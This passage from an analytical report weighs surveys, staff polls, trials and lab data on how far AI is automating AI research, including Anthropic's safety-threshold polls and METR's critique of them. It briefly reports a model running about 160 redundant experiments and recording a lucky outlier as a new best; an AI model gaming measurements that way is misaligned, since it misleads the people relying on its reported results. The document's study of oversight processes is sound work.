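
AI Impacts also asked what would happen after AI reaches human level, showing each respondent one of three versions of the question. The first version presented a short argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, it will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Respondents judged how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives each option's share of the 299 answers.

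| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents, 2023 |
|---|---|
| 81 to 100 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 61 to 80 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 41 to 60 per cent | 24 per cent |
| 21 to 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
| 0 to 20 per cent | 23 per cent |

The median answer is the middle category, "about even chance", as it was in 2016 and 2022. But 47 per cent of respondents thought the argument more likely wrong than right, while 29 per cent thought the opposite.

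The other two versions asked for probabilities at fixed times after human-level AI arrives.

| Median probability, 2023 | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress becomes dramatically faster, for example ten times | 20 per cent | 80 per cent |
| AI is vastly better than people at all professions | 10 per cent | 60 per cent |

Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but considered it a serious possibility. Their conclusion depends on the word "explosion", which implies speed. Most respondents thought that machines would eventually transform the pace of technology, but over thirty years this could happen gradually. For the two-year period, where a yes would clearly mean an explosion, the medians are only 20 and 10 per cent. The median is no better than even odds on the question about the argument, which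 is the one most favourable to an explosion.

The "about even" answer still looks high compared with the others. If the chance of a tenfold acceleration rose steadily from 20 per cent after two years to 80 per cent after thirty, it would be about 26 per cent after five. The wording may account for much of the difference. The argument is only that the loop "could" have this effect, and somebody can agree with that without expecting it to happen. People may also find a claim more plausible after reading the reasons for it, and the other two versions included none.

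These questions all concern technology in general or AI's superiority over people, not how much faster AI research would go, which Forethought asked its five interviewees. A tenfold acceleration of all technology would require factories, clinical trials and construction to keep up, so a respondent could doubt it and still expect AI research to speed up greatly.

AI Impacts asked one question that bears on AI research: how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. For computing, this meant that costs had fallen only about half as far on a logarithmic scale. Respondents thought this would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or the progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. This fits Forethought's interviews, in which most participants expected compute to limit what extra labour could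 achieve. The support is weak, because so many people answered 0 or 100 per cent that Grace and colleagues suspect some had misunderstood the question. The effect of losing half of the researchers in the past is also a poor guide to the effect of gaining hundreds of times as many.

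## Forecasting panels on whether automated research speeds up AI progress

AI Impacts asked thousands of researchers whether advanced AI would speed up technology in general, but not how much automated research would speed up AI progress. METR asked a small panel a version of the second question in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and later checks their accuracy. The results appeared in August 2025.

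The pilot had 18 participants. Ten were superforecasters, who had either finished in the top 2 per cent of a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies or built a very accurate record on a public forecasting site. METR calls the other eight "experts", but it invited people for experience in forecasting AI as well as for technical research. Of these eight, one had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a field relevant to AI, and three more had done some machine learning research. At most five therefore had a research background in AI, and few can have been working AI researchers, so the pilot mainly shows what people who forecast AI think about AI research.

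### What counts as a threefold speed-up

Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute counts both more compute and better algorithms, and METR allows about three months for adapting the older algorithms to the extra compute.

Suppose effective compute grows by a factor *g* in a normal year. Six years multiply it by *g*⁶. To achieve the same in two years, it has to grow by a factor *h* each year, where

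*h*² = *g*⁶, so *h* = *g*³

If *g* is 10, effective compute grows tenfold in a normal year, or a millionfold in six, and a thousandfold in each of the two fast years. METR calls this a threefold speed-up because each tenfold gain takes four months instead of twelve, even though the yearly growth factor is a hundred times larger.

The deadline makes the question harder to interpret. The last two-year period that counts is 2027 and 2028, and it has to contain six normal years of progress. If 2027 brought only one of them, 2028 would have to bring the other five. So a forecaster could be sure that automated research will triple the pace of progress and still give a low probability, because it might not happen until 2030. The question also doesn't require AI to be the cause. A tripling caused by a huge increase in spending on chips would count too, though both groups thought growth in physical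 compute was unlikely to accelerate much. They thought improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to accelerate.

It would also be hard to tell whether the speed-up had happened. No single benchmark can compare models of such different ability, so the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. METR found signs in participants' written explanations that some had understood the concepts differently.

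### Which evidence changed the forecasts

METR then asked for the same probability assuming AI had reached various milestones. One was outperforming humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks that take a person about a day.

| What participants assumed | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 per cent | 8 per cent |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5 per cent | 18 per cent |
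| AI scores above human performance on RE-Bench | Not significantly changed | Not significantly changed |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Divided, some much more sceptical |

RE-Bench made little difference partly because many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027. If *A* is the speed-up and *E* the evidence, consistent probabilities have to satisfy

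P(*A* | *E*) ≤ P(*A*) / P(*E*)

Someone who gives the speed-up a 20 per cent chance and the RE-Bench score an 80 per cent chance can raise their estimate for the speed-up to at most 25 per cent after seeing that score. One participant called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario". Others doubted that the benchmark measures the right skills. One expected developers to train their models to do well on the test, perhaps unintentionally, without making them better at anything else. Another cited Owen's interviews and argued that RE-Bench leaves out novelty and open-ended planning.

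When forecasters supposed that AI could outdo researchers on month-long projects, the gap between the expert and superforecaster medians shrank from 12 points to 2.5. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration, and takes this as partial support for the idea that success at longer tasks is a better sign of automated research. But almost all of the movement came from the superforecasters, while the expert median rose by only half a point. The experts may have expected this result anyway, or thought it would come too late to triple progress before 2029. Individual experts may also have changed their forecasts more than the median shows, because the median of eight answers is halfway between the fourth and fifth, and several of the others could have moved a long way without affecting it.

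The experts' forecasts rose most when they assumed that other experts considered human researchers replaceable. This makes sense if a month-long project need not include choosing what to work on. But that assumption is hardly evidence in the usual sense, because it comes close to assuming that AI has automated AI research. The superforecasters who remained sceptical must have doubted that automated researchers would make progress much faster, or that this would happen in time. Most of Forethought's interviewees expected experiments to limit progress even with an unlimited workforce, so they would have understood the first doubt.

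METR also asked about four extreme events, such as the world's energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual work) had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on this, but thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme events either way.

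By November 2026 the threefold speed-up looked less remote. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses METR's recent estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, which on a logarithmic scale means that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The estimate covers one company, and its baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, is later than the pilot's, 2018 to 2024. If progress was already faster in the later period, the target is closer than comparing 2 with 3 suggests. Progress would still have to average three times the 2018–2024 pace for two years.

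### A larger panel and a misreported question

Eighteen people are too few for a reliable median, and METR warns that participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results from 339 experts, including leading AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. A typical survey takes about 45 minutes.

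The first survey, in the summer of 2025, described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years' worth of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. In the slow one, it automates basic research tasks and handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance and the slow scenario 28 per cent.

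Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that the survey had asked participants to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030, rather than how likely each scenario was. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55 per cent of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55 per cent chance of winning.

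The difference can be large. Let *p* be a participant's probability for rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share that would choose it anyway. The share the participant should expect is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

A participant who expects the panel to be unanimous and correct (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) and gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance would answer 23 per cent. So would a participant who gives it a 5 per cent chance and expects 80 per cent of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 20 per cent to see it if it doesn't. Readers can't tell from the published average which kind of participant was more common, and some participants probably misread the question and gave their own probability.

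One of the report's authors defended the design in a reply to Bouchard. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the institute a result to score the forecasts against. This is a good reason to ask about the vote, but it doesn't justify reporting the answers as probabilities. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same correction to the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

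Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher, and that offering no slower option might bias answers towards faster progress. The author replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The objection still seems reasonable for household robots, but it has held up poorly for research and software, because by late 2026 AI had gone beyond much of what the slow scenario describes, four years ahead of the scenario's date.

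### The coding forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the panel's fourth survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, to find out whether panellists expected AI to cause an explosion in AI capabilities by improving its own development. But none of the published highlights concerns the speed of AI research. The closest is a forecast of the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contest problems. The median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030.

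Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The panel had expected this to take five years.

A reader commented on the institute's post that the hard section had only 15 problems. When the survey opened, each of the top four models had solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, so it added only two to those three. With so few problems, luck matters a great deal. The 95 per cent confidence interval for five out of 15 runs from about 12 to 62 per cent, which includes the panel's 14 per cent. The record is also the highest score of any model, so it tends to be a lucky one.

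The objection weakens GPT-5.2's result as a measure of ability, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate, because panellists were predicting the record score, including any luck. Their forecast of 14 per cent meant that the best model would go from solving one problem to solving about two in a year. The next results were also higher than they forecast. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the record at 53 per cent by the end of 2025. On a set of 15 problems that would be eight, with an interval of 27 to 79 per cent.

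Todd, who sits on the panel, had predicted 23 per cent for the end of 2026, well above most other members' forecasts. He attributes his low forecasts partly to thinking about scores in the wrong way. When progress is steady, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20, because both double the score. The median expert expected one doubling in the first year, from 7 to 14 per cent, and only slightly more than one doubling over the next four years. This forecast implied that progress would slow abruptly after 2026, which probably few panellists meant to predict. Forecasts varied, however, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 per cent by 2030.

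The survey's other questions were about companies, and the answers suggest the median expert didn't expect automated research to transform them soon. Experts predicted that the top AI companies would be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million. The figure would probably rise much more steeply if AI were about to do most of the employees' work. They expected the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, about 17 per cent a year. They thought people with no more than a year's experience would still make up about 7 per cent of new hires at large technology companies in 2040, compared with 15 per cent in 2023. Some panellists blamed AI for the low share, but others pointed to the wider economy, so hiring is a poor measure of how much research AI has automated.

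### Timelines in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a strong professional (better than nine in ten colleagues) on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. AI research is one of these occupations, so AI would have to automate most of it to count as AGI, but could do so well before it met the rest of the definition.

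This time the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, so the question still depends on the panel's future opinion. The median expert said 80 per cent. Assuming it happens, the experts gave a 50 per cent chance that it happens by 2050 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Combining these figures gives an overall chance of 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the overall chance reaches one half between those years. Superforecasters also said 80 per cent and, on the same assumption, gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

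The same survey asked about the time horizon at which AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50 per cent. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

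Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, but time horizons had recently been doubling about every four. At that faster rate, the horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd predicted six hours, and in October he thought this was on track. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Doubling every four months would reach it in early 2027.

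Panellists expected AI to have somewhat more impact than they had the previous summer. In both surveys they rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The two groups gave similar forecasts on most questions, which suggests that the huge gap in forecasts of extreme events in METR's pilot reflected the eight experts METR chose more than experts in general.

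The ninth and tenth surveys covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reuses the slow and rapid scenarios, this time as assumptions. The median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent after slow progress and 10 per cent after rapid progress. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the benefits.

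### How much the misses count against the panel

Forecasts about mathematics were just as far off. Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel's. AI reached 40 per cent a year early and 94 per cent by September 2026. In the first survey, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd reports that OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

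These cases overrepresent the panel's underestimates, because a forecast for 2030 can already have proved too slow by the end of 2026 but can't yet have proved too fast. The forecasts for the end of 2026 don't have this problem, and they were clearly too slow on coding and mathematics. The panel did better on the economy, where most forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none.

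But some forecasters have overestimated progress on benchmarks of AI research. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the results of a separate contest, in which 413 people forecast AI's progress in 2025. Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who work for the project, came 16th and 41st. They did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected AI to progress faster than it did.

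## Surveys of staff inside AI companies

Employees of frontier labs can describe the work they already give to AI, sometimes to models that nobody outside the company has used, whereas the panels had to predict what AI would be able to do. Anthropic has published a broad study of how its engineers and researchers work with AI, and a series of small polls of staff on whether a new model could replace an entry-level researcher. It used the polls to help decide whether each model needed stricter safeguards.

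### What staff delegate and what they keep

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of work with Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August 2025. Just over half of the survey respondents answered a post on the company's internal channels, and the rest were among 207 people on 20 teams whom the researchers messaged directly. The interviewees were the first 53 to respond, so people with strong feelings about Claude are probably over-represented.

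Respondents used Claude mostly for execution. Of those surveyed, 55 per cent used it daily for debugging, 42 per cent to understand existing code and 37 per cent to build new features, while few used it daily for high-level design and planning. On average they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, but more than half thought they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. Most use therefore involved a person steering Claude and checking the result.

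The question about delegation didn't specify whether full delegation allows a quick check at the end, so respondents had to decide for themselves. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, offered only five answers, each covering 20 percentage points. Somebody who could delegate nothing gave the same answer as somebody who could delegate almost one working day a week.

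The study is also less informative about AI research than its sample suggests. The questionnaire listed eleven kinds of task, nearly all in software engineering, and didn't include forming a hypothesis, choosing an experiment or interpreting a surprising result. Respondents stated how much of their job was research, but Anthropic didn't publish researchers' answers separately from engineers'. The transcripts are a little more informative about research. The team that does Claude's initial training used Claude Code to build new features 55 per cent of the time, and much of that work was running extra experiments.

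In the interviews, staff told Anthropic that they delegated work that was self-contained, tedious or easy to check. One praised Claude for everything where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Owen gave a similar reason for rating debugging as easier to automate. Staff kept high-level thinking and design decisions for themselves, as they thought these required taste or knowledge of the organisation. An engineer who knows how a team's code works can often finish a job faster than they could explain the code to Claude. Bad advice can also be hard to spot. A security engineer described one of Claude's solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a talented junior engineer might propose and only an experienced one would reject.

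People keep work they enjoy as well as work that AI does badly. One respondent was less likely to use Claude the more exciting the task was, and researchers presumably find ideas more exciting than cluster scripts. The work that staff delegated also changed. Between February and August 2025, the share of Claude Code transcripts that involved designing or planning code rose from 1 to 10 per cent, so staff were evidently willing to hand over some design work within months. This is a share of use, so it doesn't show how much design work Claude did in total, and planning a program is very different from choosing a research direction.

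Several people worried about losing the skills they need to check Claude's work, because they had learned how their systems behave by debugging them. Two of Owen's interviewees had made a similar objection to letting an agent write their experiments.

### Could a model replace an entry-level researcher?

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety tests. Until early 2026, its safety policy required additional safeguards for any model able "to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company had mainly used benchmarks to show that its models could not do this. As models began to pass the benchmarks, it gave more weight to its staff's opinions.

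The first of these polls concerned Claude Opus 4. Four members of technical staff spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, and Anthropic then asked them whether the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine learning researcher. All said no. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat the poll as evidence against the danger if fewer than half said yes and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold.

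| Model | System card | Staff asked | Thought it could replace an entry-level researcher | Estimated gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 18 | 0 | Median 100 per cent, mean 220 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0, according to Anthropic | 30 to 700 per cent, mean 152 per cent |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 18 | 1, and four others gave it even odds after three months of work on scaffolding | About fourfold |

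For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited mainly from the 30 employees who used Claude Code the most. Two of the 18 respondents called the model a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, though with significant caveats. Others said it was excellent at well-specified tasks but complained that it didn't grasp the overall goal as a colleague would. Whether the estimated gains exceed the threefold limit depends on which average is used. The median respondent estimated getting twice as much done, but the mean gain was 220 per cent, or a factor of 3.2.

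The poll mattered because the benchmarks were no longer conclusive. A score below 0.6 on one set of research tasks would have ruled out the danger, but Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. Anthropic therefore also relied on the poll and on general impressions of the model, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy made the final decision. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic named the impressions and the poll as the main grounds for its decision.

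If Anthropic had decided that the model crossed the threshold, it would have had to argue that the model was unlikely to do serious harm in pursuit of its own goals. The company made this decision matter less by promising to write such a report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This was sensible because nobody then had to settle a borderline case by polling staff. But Anthropic still used the poll to support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

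Even if Anthropic had chosen the 18 people at random, a result of zero would be compatible with up to 19 per cent of its technical staff believing that Opus 4.5 could do the job. For the first poll, of four people, the limit is 60 per cent, which is above Anthropic's criterion of half. Larger samples would reduce this uncertainty but would still measure only opinion. Under the original rule, the poll would not have counted against the model even if eight of the 18 employees had said it could replace a researcher.

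Mythos Preview was the first model that anyone in the polls considered already a replacement. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would have been lower if it had discussed the answers with respondents, but it didn't do so this time. Staff said the model's weaknesses included managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, checking its own work, and taste. In August 2025, staff had also given taste and knowledge of the organisation as their reasons for keeping design decisions to themselves.

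By then Anthropic had changed its policy. The new threshold is reached if a model can substitute for all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview met neither condition, mainly because employees who used it every day didn't find it close to replacing them. In one example Anthropic gave, the model had finished making a program faster and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to try for a lucky measurement. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. A researcher who did this would be fooling themselves, though a benchmark that rewards the best time might not penalise it. Anthropic still judged the later Mythos 5 to be well below its engineers at automated AI research.

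### What METR found wrong with one poll

Anthropic published only summaries of these polls, but it gave METR the questions and an account of the follow-up conversations for Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems. The key question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A respondent who saw a 1 per cent chance had to give the same answer as one who saw a 45 per cent chance, so even sixteen answers of "Unlikely" could not show that the risk was very low.

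The wording may also have nudged people towards that box. The survey opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the higher safety level in or out, and the label on the key table referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five of the 16 respondents nevertheless chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they either had been thinking of an easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The five may well have misread the question, but some of the other 11 could have misread it in the opposite direction, and nobody asked them. Correcting only the mistakes that raised the result will lower it, even if every correction is right. METR, which had only summaries of the conversations, saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five.

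One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and wrote in its report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that this counted a missing answer as a no. It expected Anthropic to correct the report and prepared a second version of its review on that assumption.

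METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but for different reasons. The model had proved incapable of such work in METR's own tests, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of it automating a field of research. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing. METR wants to limit such rights in future reviews to redacting sensitive information.

METR also questioned whether the poll measured the right thing. If AI did all the execution while people chose the direction, progress might speed up enormously even though no researcher was fully replaceable, and the poll couldn't have detected that change. Anthropic's new threshold covers this case. The company considers it unlikely, because so much talent and compute already go into improving models that a dramatic acceleration would probably require AI able to fill many senior roles.

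METR recommended larger samples, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1 per cent. Between February and April 2026, it also ran a much larger survey of its own, asking 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers how they use AI tools at work. For a separate report on risks from agents, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and examine unpublished evidence. With similar access, an outside group could ask staff at all four companies the same questions. Their answers would then be comparable, and employees would not have to tell their employer what they think of its product.

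### Felt and measured speed

In the broader study, respondents told Anthropic that Claude made them 50 per cent more productive on average, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. They gave their names, so they may have rated Claude more favourably than they would have anonymously, and they had to recall how they had worked twelve months before. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. Chan and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that people may also overrate a new tool while it is novel and underrate it once they are used to it. They may also leave out a task once AI does it and they no longer think of it as part of their job.

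Respondents estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude, such as small tools and extra experiments, was work that nobody would otherwise have done. That is about 16 per cent of all their work (0.59 × 0.27). If their total output is 1.5 times what it would have been without Claude, their output of work they would have done anyway is only about 1.26 times as high (1.5 × 0.84). This is a rough calculation from averages. The extra experiments may be valuable, but people had presumably left that work undone because other work mattered more.

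METR tested such estimates in a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who supplied 246 real tasks from code they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and after finishing they believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer with AI.

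They felt 1.25 times as fast (1/0.80) but were actually 0.84 times as fast (1/1.19), so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an equally large error when they reported a gain of 50 per cent, there would be no real gain. There is no reason to expect exactly the same error from different people with different tools, but the calculation shows that a reported gain of this size is not enough to establish a real one.

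Anthropic responded to METR's trial in its own study. AI helped METR's developers least in large, complex projects that they knew well, and Anthropic's staff said they avoided delegating work of that kind. Their gains might therefore be real and come from choosing the right tasks. This is a good reason to expect a higher speed-up at Anthropic, but it doesn't address the more worrying finding that people couldn't tell whether they had become faster or slower. Someone who chooses tasks by how much AI seems to help needs to be able to judge this. Some of Anthropic's respondents said they spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code.

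In February 2026 METR described a follow-up with newer tools and more developers. Developers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, though both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. Many developers were by then unwilling to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR therefore thought the true speed-up was probably higher than it had measured, and began redesigning the experiment. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is a poor guide to how the tools of late 2026 affect developers' speed.

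The size of the effect in either trial may not carry over to AI researchers. Maintainers of a mature open-source project work to strict standards on code they have known for years, whereas researchers write a lot of experimental code that they soon throw away. Anthropic's staff were happy to delegate that kind of code. Frontier labs also have better models. But faster coding doesn't shorten the wait for training runs.

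The developers' misjudgement is more likely to carry over, because it has little to do with open source. Nobody can observe how long a task would have taken without AI, and a maintainer who has fixed hundreds of similar bugs is better placed to guess than a researcher trying something for the first time. METR cited this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's poll. It was especially sceptical when respondents who had spent little time with a model guessed what it could do with better scaffolding.

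Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what the fourfold gain for Mythos Preview means. On one straightforward reading, the AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff worked four times as fast without AI. The essay predicts that progress would then be much faster than before. A fourfold gain on only selected tasks would speed up progress far less, by Amdahl's law, because the other tasks would still take as long.

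Even a true fourfold gain in productivity might not double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic expects that doubling progress would take far more than doubling staff or their productivity. The exponents from Forethought's interviews also imply less than a doubling. If fourfold productivity counts as four times the labour, progress would be 1.15 times as fast (4^0.10) on the lower exponent and 1.84 times as fast (4^0.44) on the higher one. If staff overestimated their speed as much as METR's developers did, the true gain would be about 2.7-fold, and progress would be 1.10 to 1.55 times as fast.

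## What AI had automated by late 2026, task by task

Employees' impressions are a poor measure of how much work AI does, but frontier labs also record the tasks they give to agents. OpenAI and Anthropic published some of these records in 2026, so predictions from 2023 and 2024 can now be checked against what happened. The companies chose what to publish and used their own models to grade much of the work, so their figures warrant caution.

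### Sixty tasks and a scale

Ho's task list, which Epoch AI published in June 2026, divides AI research into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing studies and systems, building code and datasets, running things, analysing the results, and communicating. Running things, for example, includes watching training runs, keeping the chips working and keeping models available to users. The list has separate entries for two parts of a task if AI might take them over at very different times. It is most detailed on tasks that involve taste, because people disagree most about those.

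Ho and colleagues also rated each of the sixty-odd tasks by how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasionally helps with a lookup or some polishing |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
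| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Ho calls the ratings quite subjective and hopes that an improved version could give forecasters a trend to extrapolate. Averaging the ratings would be a bad way to measure that trend. If 59 tasks were rated 5 and the sixtieth, choosing what to study, were rated 0, the average would be 4.9, yet no project could start without a person. The list also describes research as people do it, whereas an AI system might never need to write a memo summarising its findings, for instance, if it can pass them to other systems another way.

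Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a related measure, the share of AI research that AI performs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26 per cent of this research at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means almost the same as a 4 on Ho's scale. Anthropic weights each task by human working time, and Claude provides some of the ratings.

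### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rates that OpenAI published in November show how reliable its agents are on shorter tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without human intervention:

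| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Serving code has to stay fast and reliable for many users at once, while a researcher may run the code for an experiment only a few times. Udinmwen (2026) therefore goes too far in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* by treating the lower figure as a measure of core software engineering in general.

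A failed attempt costs time, since somebody has to notice the failure. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's work takes half an hour, and after a failure the person starts again from scratch. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the expected human time in hours is

0.5 + 3(1 − *p*)

At a success rate of 79 per cent, this comes to 1.13 hours, so the person completes such tasks 2.7 times as fast. The speed-up falls to 1.4 times at 46 per cent and 1.09 times at 25 per cent. If checking took 45 minutes, an agent with a 25 per cent success rate would save no time.

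The success rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and OpenAI warns that the kinds of tasks they chose may have changed between March and October. Such a change could in principle account for the whole improvement. For example, if agents succeeded at 70 per cent of one kind of task and 10 per cent of another, and the first kind grew from 22 per cent of delegated work in March to 60 per cent in October, the overall success rate would rise from 23 to 46 per cent with no improvement in the agents.

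This pattern would appear if researchers were learning what agents are good at. But people also tend to delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which lowers the rate, and this effect was probably strong in 2026. The Rundown AI reports that agents' running time had grown elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day. Researchers would struggle to find that much extra work without delegating tasks that suit agents less well.

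OpenAI's September analysis had another selection problem, because it left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. A classifier can determine fairly easily whether a crashed run works again, but less easily whether a proposed experiment was worth running, so the missing tasks probably included a lot of planning and analysis. In the same analysis, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the September and November figures aren't exactly comparable.

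### What METR found at Anthropic

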